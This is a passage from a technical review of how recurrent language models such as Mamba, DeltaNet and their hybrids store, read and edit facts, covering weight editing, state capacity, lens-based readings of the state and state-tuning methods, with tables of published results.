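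The indirect consequences of an edit are equally uncertain. After the Macron edit, a model might still answer "France" when the prompt describes him without naming him, as edited transformers do. Meng and colleagues also warned in 2022 that a model can guess plausible but false facts even after a successful edit. They did not test ROME on logical, spatial or numerical knowledge, and the Mamba experiments, which used the same dataset, did not either.

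An edit that works on short prompts could fail on long ones. The key for $W_o$ includes the scan output, which depends on everything in the state. The keys for $W_a$ and $W_g$ depend on the state too, through the layers below. If "Emmanuel Macron" comes after several thousand words, the key may have drifted far enough from $k^*$ that the edit takes effect only partly or not at all. Transformer keys also depend on context, so an experiment would have to compare Mamba with a transformer at several prompt lengths to show whether recurrence makes the drift worse.

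### Edits in newer recurrent models

A non-exhaustive literature search in December 2026 found no edits of individual facts in the weights of Mamba-2, Mamba-3, Falcon-Mamba, RWKV or hybrid models. It also found no work on unlearning (removing chosen knowledge from a trained model) in recurrent language models.

The nearest studies did not edit facts in Mamba's weights. Xiao (2026), in *DREAMSTATE*, trained a diffusion model to generate and edit the recurrent state of RWKV, not its stored facts. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) did change weights, in models of 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters that contain recurrent DeltaNet layers. The models proposed the changes themselves, to get better at solving problems. The two smaller models mostly tried random noise, while the largest edited along a direction it had measured in its own activations. These experiments concern general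 problem-solving, so they do not show whether a single fact can be replaced without affecting neighbouring facts.

The 2024 experiment would be easiest to repeat on Falcon-Mamba, because it has the Mamba-1 design and 7 billion parameters. Mamba-2 would need more care because it computes the timestep, $B_t$ and $C_t$ alongside the scan's input instead of from it. An edit to the part of the projection that corresponds to $W_a$ would therefore change what the layer writes to the state but not how fast the state decays. Mamba-2 also normalises the vector before $W_o$, which changes the key there.

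Mamba-3 has separate MLP layers, which ROME could edit just as it does in a transformer. A sweep over both the MLPs and the recurrent layers' output matrices would compare the two kinds of memory within one model. Both add their output directly to the residual stream, so this comparison would be fairer than the one between $W_o$ and $W_g$.

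## How does a fixed-size state store and overwrite information?

A recurrent layer updates its state at every token, and some designs do this with nearly the same formula that ROME uses to make a single, permanent edit to a weight matrix. Both the state and the matrix work as a memory that returns a value for each key. The state's limits matter for facts because whatever Mamba recalls at "Jordan" has to pass through the state to reach the end of the prompt.

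### Adding and decaying

The simplest rule stores a value $v_t$ under a key $k_t$ by adding their product to the state, and reads the state with a query $q_t$:

$$S_t = S_{t-1} + v_t k_t^\top, \qquad y_t = S_t q_t$$

The key, value and query correspond to Mamba's $B_t$, $x_t$ and $C_t$. As in Mamba's hidden attention, a reading contains a share of every stored value whose key overlaps with the query. *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* (Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber, 2021) points out that this rule matches a design from the early 1990s, in which a network with ordinary "slow" weights learns to write the "fast" weights of another network. In this view, the recurrent state is a small weight matrix that lasts for one text.

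Mamba-2's decay factor $A_t$ shrinks the whole of a head's old state before each write:

$$S_t = A_t S_{t-1} + v_t k_t^\top$$

A small $A_t$ clears the head quickly, but it can't remove one item and leave the others.

### The delta rule

DeltaNet, the design that Schlag and colleagues' work led to, replaces the addition with a correction:

$$S_t = S_{t-1} + b_t\,(v_t - S_{t-1}k_t)\,k_t^\top$$

The layer first reads the value the state currently returns for the new key. It subtracts this from the new value and writes only the difference. The write strength $b_t$, normally between 0 and 1, also depends on the current token. If the key has length one, $b_t = 1$ replaces the old value completely and $b_t = 0$ leaves it unchanged. *Gated Delta Networks* (Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh, 2024) combined this rule with Mamba-2's decay. The resulting layer, Gated DeltaNet, shrinks the old state before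 making the correction.

Suppose the state is a single row, $(1, 0)$, which returns 1 for the key $(1, 0)$. The layer now has to store the value 2 under the key $(0.6, 0.8)$. Adding gives

$$(1, 0) + 2 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (2.2, 1.6)$$

The new key already returns 0.6, so the delta rule writes only the missing 1.4, and the state becomes $(1.84, 1.12)$.

| Rule | New state | Reading for the old key | Reading for the new key |
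|---|---|---|---|
| Adding | (2.2, 1.6) | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| Adding, with decay 0.5 | (1.7, 1.6) | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| Delta rule, $b = 1$ | (1.84, 1.12) | 1.84 | 2 |
| Delta rule, $b = 1$, with decay 0.5 | (1.52, 1.36) | 1.52 | 2 |

A perfect memory would return 1 for the old item and 2 for the new one. Only the delta rule returns the new value correctly, and no rule preserves the old one. The readings of 1.7 and 1.52 are closer to 1 than 1.84 is, even though decay has halved the old value, because the rest of each reading comes from the new item.

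The difference is clearest when a text contains a revision of an earlier statement. If the layer stores 3 under the original key $(1, 0)$, adding gives a reading of 4, the sum of the old and new values, while the delta rule gives 3.

### The same formula as ROME

The state $(1.84, 1.12)$ is also the matrix that ROME produced from the same numbers when its covariance $C$ was the identity. With that choice of $C$, ROME's update becomes

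$$W' = W + \frac{(v^* - Wk^*)\,k^{*\top}}{k^{*\top}k^*}$$

which is the delta rule with $b = 1/(k^\top k)$. Signal-processing engineers know this rule as normalised least mean squares, a label that *DeltaNet-PC* (2026) also applies to DeltaNet. MEMIT has a counterpart too. For a single fact, with $C_0$ equal to the identity, its formula is the delta rule with $b = 1/(1 + k^\top k)$. A recurrent layer called Longhorn, which Yang and colleagues include in their comparison of update rules, uses the same step when its own strength parameter is 1.

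The delta rule lacks ROME's real covariance, which steers an edit away from directions that other keys use. *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (2025) explains that the rule comes from a regression problem. The rule takes one gradient step to reduce the error on the current pair, without accounting for the effect on earlier pairs. The Mesa layer instead fits the state to all the pairs so far. In the example, it would reach $(1, 1.75)$, which returns both values correctly. ROME gives the same answer when $C$ comes from the stored key. Yang and colleagues note that such rules are harder to train in parallel.

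The comparison between the delta rule and ROME covers only their formulas. The delta rule updates a memory that lasts for one prompt, while ROME permanently changes the model's weights. ROME also searches for a value that makes the model give a chosen answer, whereas a recurrent layer computes its value from the current token. The similarity therefore gives no reason to expect that DeltaNet keeps trained facts in its state, or that its weights are easier to edit than Mamba's.

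### How many keys the state can keep apart

A new item disturbs an old one only if their keys overlap, as in a ROME edit. *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* (2026) observes that this holds for both the additive rule and the delta rule. It proposes a rule under which the old item is also left intact if its value is at right angles to the new item's value.

At most $n$ keys of $n$ numbers each can be at right angles to one another, so Schlag and colleagues concluded that storing more than $n$ items must cause retrieval errors. In the 1.3-billion-parameter Gated DeltaNet, each head has keys of 128 numbers and can keep up to 128 items fully separate. Each layer has 16 such heads. In Mamba-1, all channels in a layer share the same keys, which have 16 numbers by default, so by this count a layer can keep only 16 items fully separate. Past the limit, new writes overwrite old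 ones along the directions their keys share, according to *A Hippocampus for Linear Attention* (2026).

A language model can tolerate some error, however, because it only has to pick the right token, not reproduce an exact vector. *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (Lindqvist and Orvieto, 2026) measured this looser limit by training small models on lists of random key-value pairs and then asking for the values. Models with 1,024 numbers in the state retrieved close to 32 pairs, although each of their four heads had keys of only 16 numbers. Accuracy fell gradually as the lists grew.

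Across three state sizes, the number of pairs retrieved was about the size of the state divided by 32. With a larger vocabulary, which adds more possible wrong answers, the divisor rose to 36. The number of parameters and the arrangement of heads mattered much less than state size. Lindqvist and Orvieto predicted from these results that one layer of their 340-million-parameter language models could learn to retrieve about 3,600 pairs. They trained such a layer on lists of up to 4,096 pairs, and it retrieved 3,442 with the delta rule and 3,018 with plain addition.

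The ratio may not apply to Mamba-1, because these experiments only tested heads whose keys and values differed in length by at most a factor of four. A Mamba-1 layer pairs 16-number keys with 5,120 channels.

### What decay forgets

Decay makes room, but it removes useful and useless items at the same rate. Yang and colleagues compared three models of 1.3 billion parameters on finding a detail hidden in a long text. The figures are percentages of correct answers from late 2024:

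| Hidden detail and surrounding text | Tokens | Mamba-2 | DeltaNet | Gated DeltaNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passkey in repeated filler | 8,000 | 30.4 | 98.8 | 91.8 |
| Number in real essays | 4,000 | 56.2 | 18.6 | 92.2 |
| Long identifier in real essays | 4,000 | 4.6 | 22.4 | 27.6 |

Repeated filler gives a model almost nothing else to store, so the passkey survives unless decay erases it, as Mamba-2's did in most trials. Real essays contain many things that a model might store, and DeltaNet, which has no decay, could not clear them quickly. Gated DeltaNet did well on both kinds of text, but even its state could seldom hold a long random identifier across 4,000 tokens.

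### Copying and recall in 2024

Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, proved a limit on copying for every model with a fixed-size state. If the state has $m$ bits and the text consists of $L$ random tokens from a vocabulary of $D$, the chance of an error-free copy is at most

$$\frac{2^m}{D^L}$$

To copy random text accurately, a state-space model needs a state that grows in proportion to the text's length. A two-layer transformer has been proved able to copy such text with very few errors, and its width needs to grow only with the logarithm of the text's length.

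The bound is extremely loose for real models. At 16 bits per number, the 5.2 million numbers in Mamba-2.8B's state could in principle encode more than five million tokens. Yet when Jelassi and colleagues had pretrained models copy passages with the words shuffled, Mamba-2.8B never reproduced a 300-token passage without a mistake. They also gave the models a list of names and telephone numbers and asked for one person's number. With 70 or more entries in the list, a Pythia transformer with 410 million parameters did better than Mamba-2.8B.

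Models trained from scratch on copying showed a similar gap. Transformers needed about a hundredth as many examples as Mamba to learn to copy strings of up to 300 letters. When all the models had learned to copy strings of up to 50 letters, Mamba's accuracy dropped to zero on strings only slightly longer.

Mamba's disadvantage disappeared in one variant of a task in which models had to find a short sequence in a text and output what came after it. When the sequence to look for came at the end, Mamba did poorly on texts longer than those in training, because it had to keep the whole text in its state. When the sequence came first, Mamba could ignore everything that didn't match, and it performed as well as the best transformer. Performance therefore depends on how much the state must hold at once, as well as on the length of the text.

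Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2024), in *Simple linear attention language models balance the recall-throughput tradeoff*, varied the size of the state in several architectures. Within each architecture, a larger state nearly always meant better recall of key-value pairs. They then trained language models of about 1.3 billion parameters on the same 10 billion tokens:

| Test | Transformer | Mamba |
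|---|---|---|
| Extracting facts from web pages (SWDE) | 41.97 | 25.93 |
| Extracting facts from PDF documents (FDA) | 73.23 | 12.89 |
| Questions about a given passage (SQuAD) | 36.19 | 28.20 |
| Common-sense questions, average | 47.64 | 46.84 |

Mamba was far behind where the answer stood in a long prompt and nearly level on common-sense questions, whose prompts are short.

### Capacity that training leaves unused

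Newer work by Lindqvist and Orvieto puts more of the blame for these failures on training, whereas in 2024 the size of the state seemed the natural explanation. If one layer can learn to retrieve thousands of pairs, a language model that cannot retrieve one telephone number from among 70 has probably not learned to use its state well. Their attention-based language model learned to copy from its prompt through ordinary training, while a comparable recurrent model did not do so reliably. After further training on copying, the recurrent model reproduced long passages accurately.

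Ordinary text provides little training in recalling earlier word pairs. In a sample of educational web pages, only 1.7% of tokens completed a rare word pair that had already appeared in the same text. Lindqvist and Orvieto provided more of this training during the last fifth of the training run by repeating sentences within the text and giving more weight to predictions that benefit from a long context. Together, the two changes closed the gap with the ordinarily trained attention model on distant rare pairs without changing the architecture or state size, though general language modelling became slightly worse.

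Their largest models had 340 million parameters. Their recurrent language models used DeltaNet and related layers inside a transformer-style block, not Mamba. Whether more training would help Mamba-2.8B as much is untested. Still, a model's failure to recall something from a prompt is no longer good evidence that its state lacked the capacity to store it.

### Separating erasing from writing

In the delta rule, the single number $b_t$ decides both how much of the old value to remove and how much of the new one to store. Gated DeltaNet-2, which Hatamizadeh, Choi and Kautz (2026), in *Gated DeltaNet-2*, introduced in May 2026, makes these decisions separately:

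$$\bar S = S_{t-1}A_t, \qquad S_t = \bar S + \big(w_t \otimes v_t - \bar S\,(e_t \otimes k_t)\big)\,k_t^\top$$

The erase gate $e_t$ has one number for each entry of the key, and the write gate $w_t$ has one for each entry of the value. $A_t$ is now a diagonal matrix, so each entry of the key has its own decay rate. In the earlier example, the ordinary delta rule with $b = 0.5$ gives a reading of 1.3 for the new key, half of the new value plus half of the old reading. With the erase gate at 1 and the write gate at 0.5, the old reading is erased completely and the new reading is 1, half of the new value.

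The researchers trained 1.3-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens, with states of equal size, and averaged accuracy over six tests of recall from documents. The hybrids add attention over a sliding window of 2,000 tokens:

| Recurrent layer | Recurrent only | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| Mamba-2 | 26.84 | 39.74 |
| Mamba-3, basic version | 27.03 | 41.01 |
| Mamba-3, multi-input version | 28.35 | 40.11 |
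| Gated DeltaNet | 28.09 | 39.11 |
| Kimi Delta Attention | 28.67 | 40.14 |
| Gated DeltaNet-2 | 29.88 | 42.28 |

The average score rose from Gated DeltaNet's 28.09 to 29.88 in the recurrent models, and from 39.11 to 42.28 in the hybrids. The gains over the closest competing models were smaller, at 1.21 and 1.27 points. A plain transformer scored 38.07. The hybrid scores are weak evidence about the state, because the test documents were cut to 2,000 tokens and the attention window could cover nearly all of them.

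Separate gates account for only part of the gain. When Hatamizadeh and colleagues forced the erase and write gates to be equal and changed nothing else, the recurrent average was 29.52, 0.36 points lower than with separate gates. Replacing the delta correction with plain addition lowered the average by 0.80 points, and it lowered accuracy on one of the hidden-detail tests, at 2,000 tokens, from 89.8% to 72.1%. Correcting the old value evidently helps most when many items share the state.

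Gated DeltaNet-2 averaged 29.87 over three training runs, with a standard deviation of 0.12, so the improvement is unlikely to be chance. But it is small compared with the differences between papers. In 2024, Yang and colleagues measured a higher score, 30.6, for the original Gated DeltaNet with the same model size, number of training tokens and six tests. The improvement was also uneven, since on the same hidden-detail test at 4,000 tokens, Gated DeltaNet-2 found the detail in 31.8% of trials, compared with 60.6% for its predecessor.

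### What the limits mean for stored facts

None of these limits applies directly to facts in the weights, so poor recall from long prompts does not show that the weights store facts poorly. Jelassi and colleagues say that their bound restricts only the memory that depends on the input, and it holds however many parameters a model has. To complete "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the state has to carry the player or the sport, and perhaps the relation, over a few tokens. These few items fit within even the strict count of 16 for one Mamba-1 layer.

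Several results fit this view. On short SQuAD passages, Mamba-2.8B and the Pythia model of the same size did about equally well, and Mamba fell behind only as the passages grew. In *Understanding and Enhancing Mamba-Transformer Hybrids for Memory Recall and Language Modeling*, Lee, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained 17 recurrent, attention-based and hybrid models under the same conditions. Language modelling performance correlated at 0.81 with common-sense reasoning but at only 0.54 with recall from the prompt. A model can thus predict text and answer short questions well but recall poorly from its prompt.

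Lindqvist and Orvieto's results separate the two memories more directly. When a rare token first appeared in a text, no model could copy it, and the recurrent models' loss was within 0.06 nats of the attention model's. When the token appeared again at least 512 tokens later, following the same token as before, the recurrent models' loss was 0.52 to 0.85 nats higher, so their deficit arose almost entirely where copying would have helped. Predicting rare tokens doesn't test factual knowledge, though, and nobody has shown from such figures that recurrent models store as many facts as transformers.

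Factual tests with long prompts can also fail to distinguish what a model remembers from the prompt from what it learned in training. In one experiment, Lindqvist and Orvieto replaced the answer in a document with a different one and asked the original trivia question. The attention model gave the new answer in 16.4% of cases and a recurrent model in 14.4%. When the prompt instead ended with the four words that came before the answer in the document, the figures rose to 73.8% and 60.3%. A low score on the original question could mean that the state had lost the new answer, that the model used what it had learned in training instead, or that it hadn't connected the question with the passage.

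A model can still fail to output a fact stored in its weights because the state loses it. If a long clause separates "Michael Jordan" from "plays the sport of", the model may retrieve the sport at the name and lose it before the end of the prompt. The same could happen to a fact that ROME has edited. If the model answers correctly when asked again in a short prompt, the weights still hold the fact and the loss occurred in the state.

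## Can a fact be read or changed in the recurrent state itself?

Activation patching shows that a vector matters for an answer, but not what the vector represents. To find out whether Mamba's state carries "basketball" or only "Michael Jordan", a researcher has to translate the state into words. In September 2026, Wang and Reid did this by adapting the Jacobian lens, a method developed for transformers. They read unstated concepts from the state in every Mamba version they tested. Editing the state often made a model say a different concept, but rarely made it reason from that concept.

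### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced the lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. A small change to the residual stream $h$ at one token passes through the layers above and alters the final residual stream at that token and at later ones. For each layer $\ell$, the researchers average the Jacobian (the matrix of derivatives) of this effect over positions and over a thousand prompts:

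$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\,t,\;t' \ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h^{(\text{final})}_{t'}}{\partial h^{(\ell)}_{t}}\right]$$

The method reads a vector by multiplying it by $J_\ell$ and applying the model's usual last steps, which give every token in the vocabulary a score. The highest-scoring tokens are those the vector would make the model more likely to say now or later, on average across many contexts. Without the averaging, the result would also reflect how a particular prompt uses the concept.

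Hernandez and colleagues also averaged Jacobians, but separately for each relation, whereas the Jacobian lens uses one matrix per layer regardless of relation. For example, given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the Jacobian lens shows "spider" in the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, although that word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. Gurnee and colleagues say the tuned lens is less useful here because it tends to skip such intermediate steps and show the final answer.

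The lens works mainly with single tokens, and a word like "photoperiodism" may be split into several tokens (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). According to the same review, the most informative layers in Claude Sonnet 4.5 are at roughly 38% to 92% of the model's depth.

### From the residual stream to the state

A layer's state $S_t$ affects the final residual stream through the layer's current output $y_t$ and through the states that follow. Wang and Reid's main state lens covers both paths. Let $R_t$ be the derivative through $y_t$ alone and $G_t$ the derivative through both. Because the recurrence is linear in the state, they can compute $G_t$ backwards from the end of the text:

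$$G_t = R_t + G_{t+1}A_{t+1}$$

Averaging $G_t$ over positions and prompts gives the state lens $J^S$. A second version averages only $R_t$. In Mamba-1 2.8B, the lens for one layer converts a state of 81,920 numbers into a vector of 2,560. All the lenses were fitted on 1,000 passages of Wikipedia text and were not trained to find particular concepts.

The lens for $h$ and the lens for $S$ both produce vectors in the coordinates of the final residual stream, so their readings can be added. Each combined reading below is the sum of the two vectors after each is scaled to length one.

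### Recovering unstated concepts

The test used six kinds of prompt, each with a known intermediate concept, such as the spider in the question about legs. The score depends on the best rank that the concept reaches in any layer. A concept ranked first scores 1, one ranked tenth scores about 0.5, and one that never enters the top 100 scores 0. These are the averages for Mamba-2, with a control in which the researchers shuffled the entries of the state before reading it:

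| Prompts | From $h$ | From $S$ | From both | From shuffled $S$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-step questions | 0.475 | 0.557 | 0.679 | 0.021 |
| Multilingual | 0.362 | 0.615 | 0.647 | 0.056 |
| Order of operations | 0.460 | 0.795 | 0.807 | 0.164 |
| Poetry | 0.029 | 0.101 | 0.114 | 0.049 |
| Association | 0.058 | 0.237 | 0.231 | 0.022 |
| Typing errors | 0.303 | 0.706 | 0.714 | 0.040 |

The state gave better readings than the residual stream on all six kinds of prompt in Mamba-2, five in Mamba-1, five in one Mamba-3 variant and four in another. For these counts, Wang and Reid used whichever version of the state lens did better on each kind of prompt. Adding the state to the residual stream helped on at least five kinds in every Mamba model. On multi-step questions, the combined reading scored 0.554 in Mamba-1 and 0.484 in one Mamba-3 variant.

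Some advantage for the state is expected, since $S$ also holds what the layer wrote at earlier tokens. In Pythia-2.8B, which has no recurrent state, the lens scored 0.470 on multi-step questions, almost the same as on Mamba-2's residual stream. Mamba's residual stream is therefore not unusually hard to read, and the state provides information that reading $h$ at one token misses. On multi-step, multilingual and arithmetic prompts, the state's best readings also came from earlier layers than the residual stream's.

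The benefit was less consistent in Nemotron 3.5, the hybrid model, where adding the state helped on four of the six kinds of prompt. The lenses do not read its attention cache, which may hold some of the missing information.

### Seattle and May

Wang and Reid tracked one concept through an unfinished sentence about what lies north of the US state with the Space Needle. Mamba-2 correctly completes it with "Canada". At the end of "Needle", both lenses show "Seattle", which the prompt never mentions. In the state of layer 28, "Seattle" then stays ranked first through the last token. In the residual stream, it drops out of the top 100 in every layer during "its northern border", then returns to first place at the last token, in a later layer.

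The model appears to retrieve a fact at the subject and carry it forward in the state. This is the most direct evidence so far that the state can carry a recalled fact as well as the subject's identity. But answering the question strictly requires Washington, not Seattle, so the model may have recalled the city without using it to reach "Canada".

A question about emeralds gave the opposite result. To answer it, Mamba-2 must identify the month whose birthstone is the emerald, and it correctly gives that month's number, 5. "May" becomes readable in the residual stream near the end of the prompt but never enters the state's top 100. This may be because the model retrieves "May" so late that few tokens remain to carry it across. Wang and Reid chose both examples by hand and give no figures for how common each pattern is.

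### Reading an 80-word list

To avoid relying on chosen examples, they gave the models lists of 80 names and places. At each comma, they counted how many of the words so far were among the lens's top five in at least one layer. Over the last quarter of the list, the average was 7.5 words in the state of Mamba-1, 6.7 in Mamba-2, 5.9 in Mamba-3 and 3.1 in Nemotron, compared with 2.1 in Pythia's residual stream.

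The number depends heavily on how the researchers counted. When they read 23 of Mamba-2's layers instead of 63, the average was only 3.1. Another method, which breaks the lens's output into a combination of up to 25 words, found 18.6 words in Mamba-2 and 18.7 in Mamba-1. A transformer keeps earlier words in its attention cache, so the comparison with Pythia doesn't show that transformers remember less. The test shows that several earlier words remain readable in the state at once, but not how many the model could repeat.

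### Three ways to edit a concept

The lens also supplies a direction for each word, which a researcher can use to replace one concept with another. Let $a$ be the direction for the old concept and $b$ the direction for the new one, both of length one, and treat the state as one long vector. The simplest edit removes the old concept's component and adds the same amount of the new one:

$$S' = S + (S \cdot a)(b - a)$$

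Coordinate exchange, which Gurnee and colleagues used for transformers, swaps the amounts of the two concepts. With $V = [a\;\,b]$, its pseudoinverse $V^+$ and a matrix $P$ that exchanges two numbers, it is

$$S' = S + V(P - I)V^+S$$

Wang and Reid's own method, sign-guarded steering, differs from the first formula only in taking the absolute value:

$$S' = S + |S \cdot a|\,(b - a)$$

The same formulas apply to $h$. To see why the sign matters, suppose that the two directions are at right angles, and write the vector as (amount of old concept, amount of new concept):

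| Before | Simple transfer | Exchange | Sign-guarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | (0, 3) | (1, 2) | (0, 3) |
| (−2, 1) | (0, −1) | (1, −2) | (−4, 3) |

When the old concept has a negative component, the first two edits reduce the new concept instead of strengthening it. The sign-guarded edit always moves the vector towards the new concept, although the layers above may still respond differently.

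All these edits cover every token of the prompt and the middle half of the layers, though in some models the state edits cover only a sample of those layers. The edits therefore can't show which layer or token matters. Edits to the state also accumulate, because each edited state feeds into the next.

### Making the model say a concept

In the first intervention test, the model answers a request such as "Name a country". In one case, Mamba-1 would answer "Canada", and the edit replaces Canada with Brazil. Brazil starts at rank 20 among the candidates for the next token, and a trial succeeds if the new word enters the top five.

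| Model | Trials | Exchange, $h$ and $S$ | Sign-guarded, $h$ and $S$ | Sign-guarded, $S$ only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-1 2.8B | 446 | 85 | 426 | 290 |
| Mamba-2 2.7B | 335 | 114 | 333 | 258 |
| Mamba-3 1.5B | 728 | 207 | 677 | 662 |
| Nemotron 3.5 | 621 | 130 | 621 | 489 |
| Pythia-2.8B ($h$ only) | 399 | 242 | 298 | – |

In Mamba-2, the new word was the most probable token in 314 of the 333 successes. Random directions of matching size had almost no effect. When the researchers edited only the state, random edits succeeded in no trials in Mamba-1 and Mamba-2, at most 10 in Mamba-3, and at most 17 in Nemotron.

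Sign-guarded edits may succeed partly because they are larger, since Wang and Reid did not match their size to that of the exchanges. In a separate check on Mamba-2's state, they limited the sign-guarded edits to a small fixed size. Only 49 of the 335 new words then entered the top five, but 332 moved up in rank. Reversing the direction of the full-size edit produced no successes. The direction therefore matters, but the high success rate also needs a large edit. The sign-guarded method is not always the best, since the simple transfer succeeded in all 399 of Pythia's trials.

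In another test, Wang and Reid injected a single concept, such as lightning, while asking the model whether it detected an inserted thought. They began the answer with a statement that it did, so the model only had to supply the right word. After an injection into the state, Nemotron gave the right word in 93 of 99 trials and Mamba-3 in 49 of 101, but Mamba-2 in only 4 of 99 and Mamba-1 in none. Injections into the residual stream worked in 6 trials in Mamba-3 and in none in the other three models. Because Wang and Reid supplied the claim of detection, the test shows that inserted content can reach the output but doesn't show that the models detect it unprompted.

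### Making the model reason from it

A successful fact edit should also change answers that depend on the new fact. Wang and Reid tested this kind of effect with 90 two-step questions. One asks for the first name of a scientist the prompt describes but doesn't name. The model has to identify Einstein and answer "Albert". If the edit replaces Einstein with Newton, the right answer becomes "Isaac".

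| Model | Correct before editing | Exchange | Sign-guarded, $h$ and $S$ | Sign-guarded, $S$ only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-1 2.8B | 20 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Mamba-2 2.7B | 25 | 7 | 6 | 2 |
| Mamba-3 1.5B | 27 | 6 | 0 | 16 |
| Nemotron 3.5 | 49 | 15 | 1 | 5 |
| Pythia-2.8B ($h$ only) | 19 | 5 | 2 | – |

The unedited models already gave the edit's target answer in up to 2 of the 90 cases, and models with random edits did so in at most 3. Several results in the table are therefore hardly better than chance.

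When an exchange failed, the model usually kept its original first token. When a sign-guarded edit to both $h$ and $S$ failed, the models often output the inserted concept itself, such as "Newton" instead of "Isaac" (37 trials in Mamba-2 and 74 in Mamba-3). An edit strong enough to put a word into the output may prevent the model from using that word in any other way.

Mamba-3 did much better with edits to the state alone. Of its 16 successes, 15 were new, and random edits of the same size produced 1 success. When the researchers also edited the residual stream, all 16 successes disappeared, and in 11 of those trials the model said the inserted concept instead. The two edits do not always conflict. With the simple transfer, Mamba-3 gave the requested answer in 12 trials when the researchers edited the state alone and in 14 when they edited both. In Nemotron, the simple transfer worked in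 31 trials when applied to the residual stream, in none when applied to the state, and in 31 when applied to both.

Low accuracy limits what these numbers can show, because a model that can't answer the original question may not know the answer to the altered one either. But even among the questions each model first answered correctly, exchange succeeded in only 5 of 25 cases in Mamba-2, 2 of 27 in Mamba-3 and 15 of 49 in Nemotron.

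Gurnee and colleagues had far more success with exchanges in much more capable transformers. On 50 two-step questions, they obtained the requested answer in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Pythia, also a transformer, did as badly as the Mamba models, so recurrence is probably not the main reason for Mamba's poor results. Size and training are more likely causes.

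A removal experiment in Mamba-2 gives another reason not to assume that the model uses whatever can be read from its state. Wang and Reid removed up to ten of the most prominent concepts from the state at every token in all 33 middle layers. Mamba-2 still gave the right answer to all 37 questions it had answered correctly before. It may have relied on the residual stream, or on parts of the state that the lens does not capture.

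### Supplying the fact in the prompt

Each of these interventions lasts for one prompt, unlike the weight edits that Sen Sharma and colleagues made.

The most practical way to put a new fact into the state is to write it in the prompt. *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines in-context knowledge editing as adding selected demonstrations to the prompt while the weights stay frozen. Some of these demonstrations restate the new fact.

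A model's answer does not always follow the prompt. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) compares earlier measurements, which differ widely. In 2021, Longpre and colleagues replaced names in passages and found that models kept their trained answer 47% of the time. In 2024, Xie and colleagues used fluently written false evidence, and models followed it 96% of the time. A plausible false passage can also lower accuracy when the model should rely on its own knowledge. When Sun and colleagues tested this in 2025, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 89.2% to 33.7%.

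Reasoning from a supplied fact is harder than repeating it, and the same is true of a fact edited into the state. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) gave models a false premise and a two-step question that also required knowledge from training. The models often ignored the premise, or relied on it so heavily that they failed to use that knowledge. Simple fine-tuning did not solve the problem.

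A recurrent model also has to keep the supplied fact in its state until the fact is needed. *Just read twice* (2024) proposes repeating the context in the prompt, so that the model's state already contains information from the whole text when the second reading begins.

### Saving the state after reading

Reading the same facts before every question takes time, but an operator can store the state that results and load it later. Gopal, Pirbadian and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Memory for Edge Language Models*, prove that this is equivalent to reading the text again. The update depends only on the old state and the current token, not on the token's position. If $F(S, c)$ is the state after reading text $c$ from state $S$, then reading $c$ and a question $q$ in one go gives

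$$F(S_0, cq) = F(F(S_0, c), q)$$

On the small device the system was designed for, the 1.2-billion-parameter model takes about 27 seconds to process 512 tokens, but finding and loading the stored state takes less than 6 milliseconds. The model still has to process the question, and it loses as much information from the stored text as it would have after processing that text normally.

In a Mamba model, the operator must save the convolution's last few inputs too, as Liu, Achille and colleagues (2025) note in *PICASO*. Their method combines the states of several documents. For a single layer that reads $c_1$ and then $c_2$ from an empty state, the result is exactly

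$$S(c_1c_2) = A(c_2)\,S(c_1) + S(c_2)$$

where $A(c_2)$ is the total decay over the second document. In a model with many layers this is only an approximation, because the upper layers would have processed the second document differently after reading the first. Liu and colleagues average over different orders of the documents, so that the last one does not dominate. This achieved 91% of the improvement from giving the model the full text and was 5.4 times as fast. With less than a day of fine-tuning, Mamba-2 2.7B did as well as with the full text on WikiText. These tests measured how well stored text helped the model, and not whether a stored false statement could override a fact in its weights.

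### Learning a starting state

Instead of obtaining a starting state from text, researchers can train one directly with the weights frozen. A learned state $S_0$ adds this term to the output at token $t$:

$$C_t\,A_tA_{t-1}\cdots A_1\,S_0$$

The product of decay factors shrinks as the prompt grows, so the effect fades. Kang, Galim and colleagues (2025), in *State-offset Tuning*, avoid this by adding a learned constant $S'$ each time the layer reads its state, which changes the output to $y_t + C_tS'$. They compared the two methods in Mamba with prefix-tuning, which trains artificial tokens in front of the prompt, and with LoRA, which trains low-rank changes to the weights:

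| Method | Writing database queries (Spider) | Language understanding (GLUE) |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix-tuning | 39.7 | 68.6 |
| Learned initial state | 51.8 | 77.4 |
| State offset | 57.4 | 78.5 |
| LoRA | 56.3 | 78.3 |

Kang and colleagues also show that, in a simpler state-space layer with fixed coefficients, a prefix can affect later tokens only through the state it leaves behind. A learned initial state can therefore do anything a prefix can do in such a layer.

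*S0 Tuning* (Young, 2026) trained initial states for two hybrid models on about 48 correct solutions to programming problems. Qwen3.5-4B's score on the remaining problems rose from 48.8% to 72.2%, compared with 61.5% for LoRA. The score of FalconH1-7B, which contains Mamba-2 layers, rose from 40.5% to 71.8%, about the same as with LoRA. The learned state for Qwen is a 48-megabyte file that an operator can load or remove without changing the weights, so this kind of edit can last beyond a single prompt.

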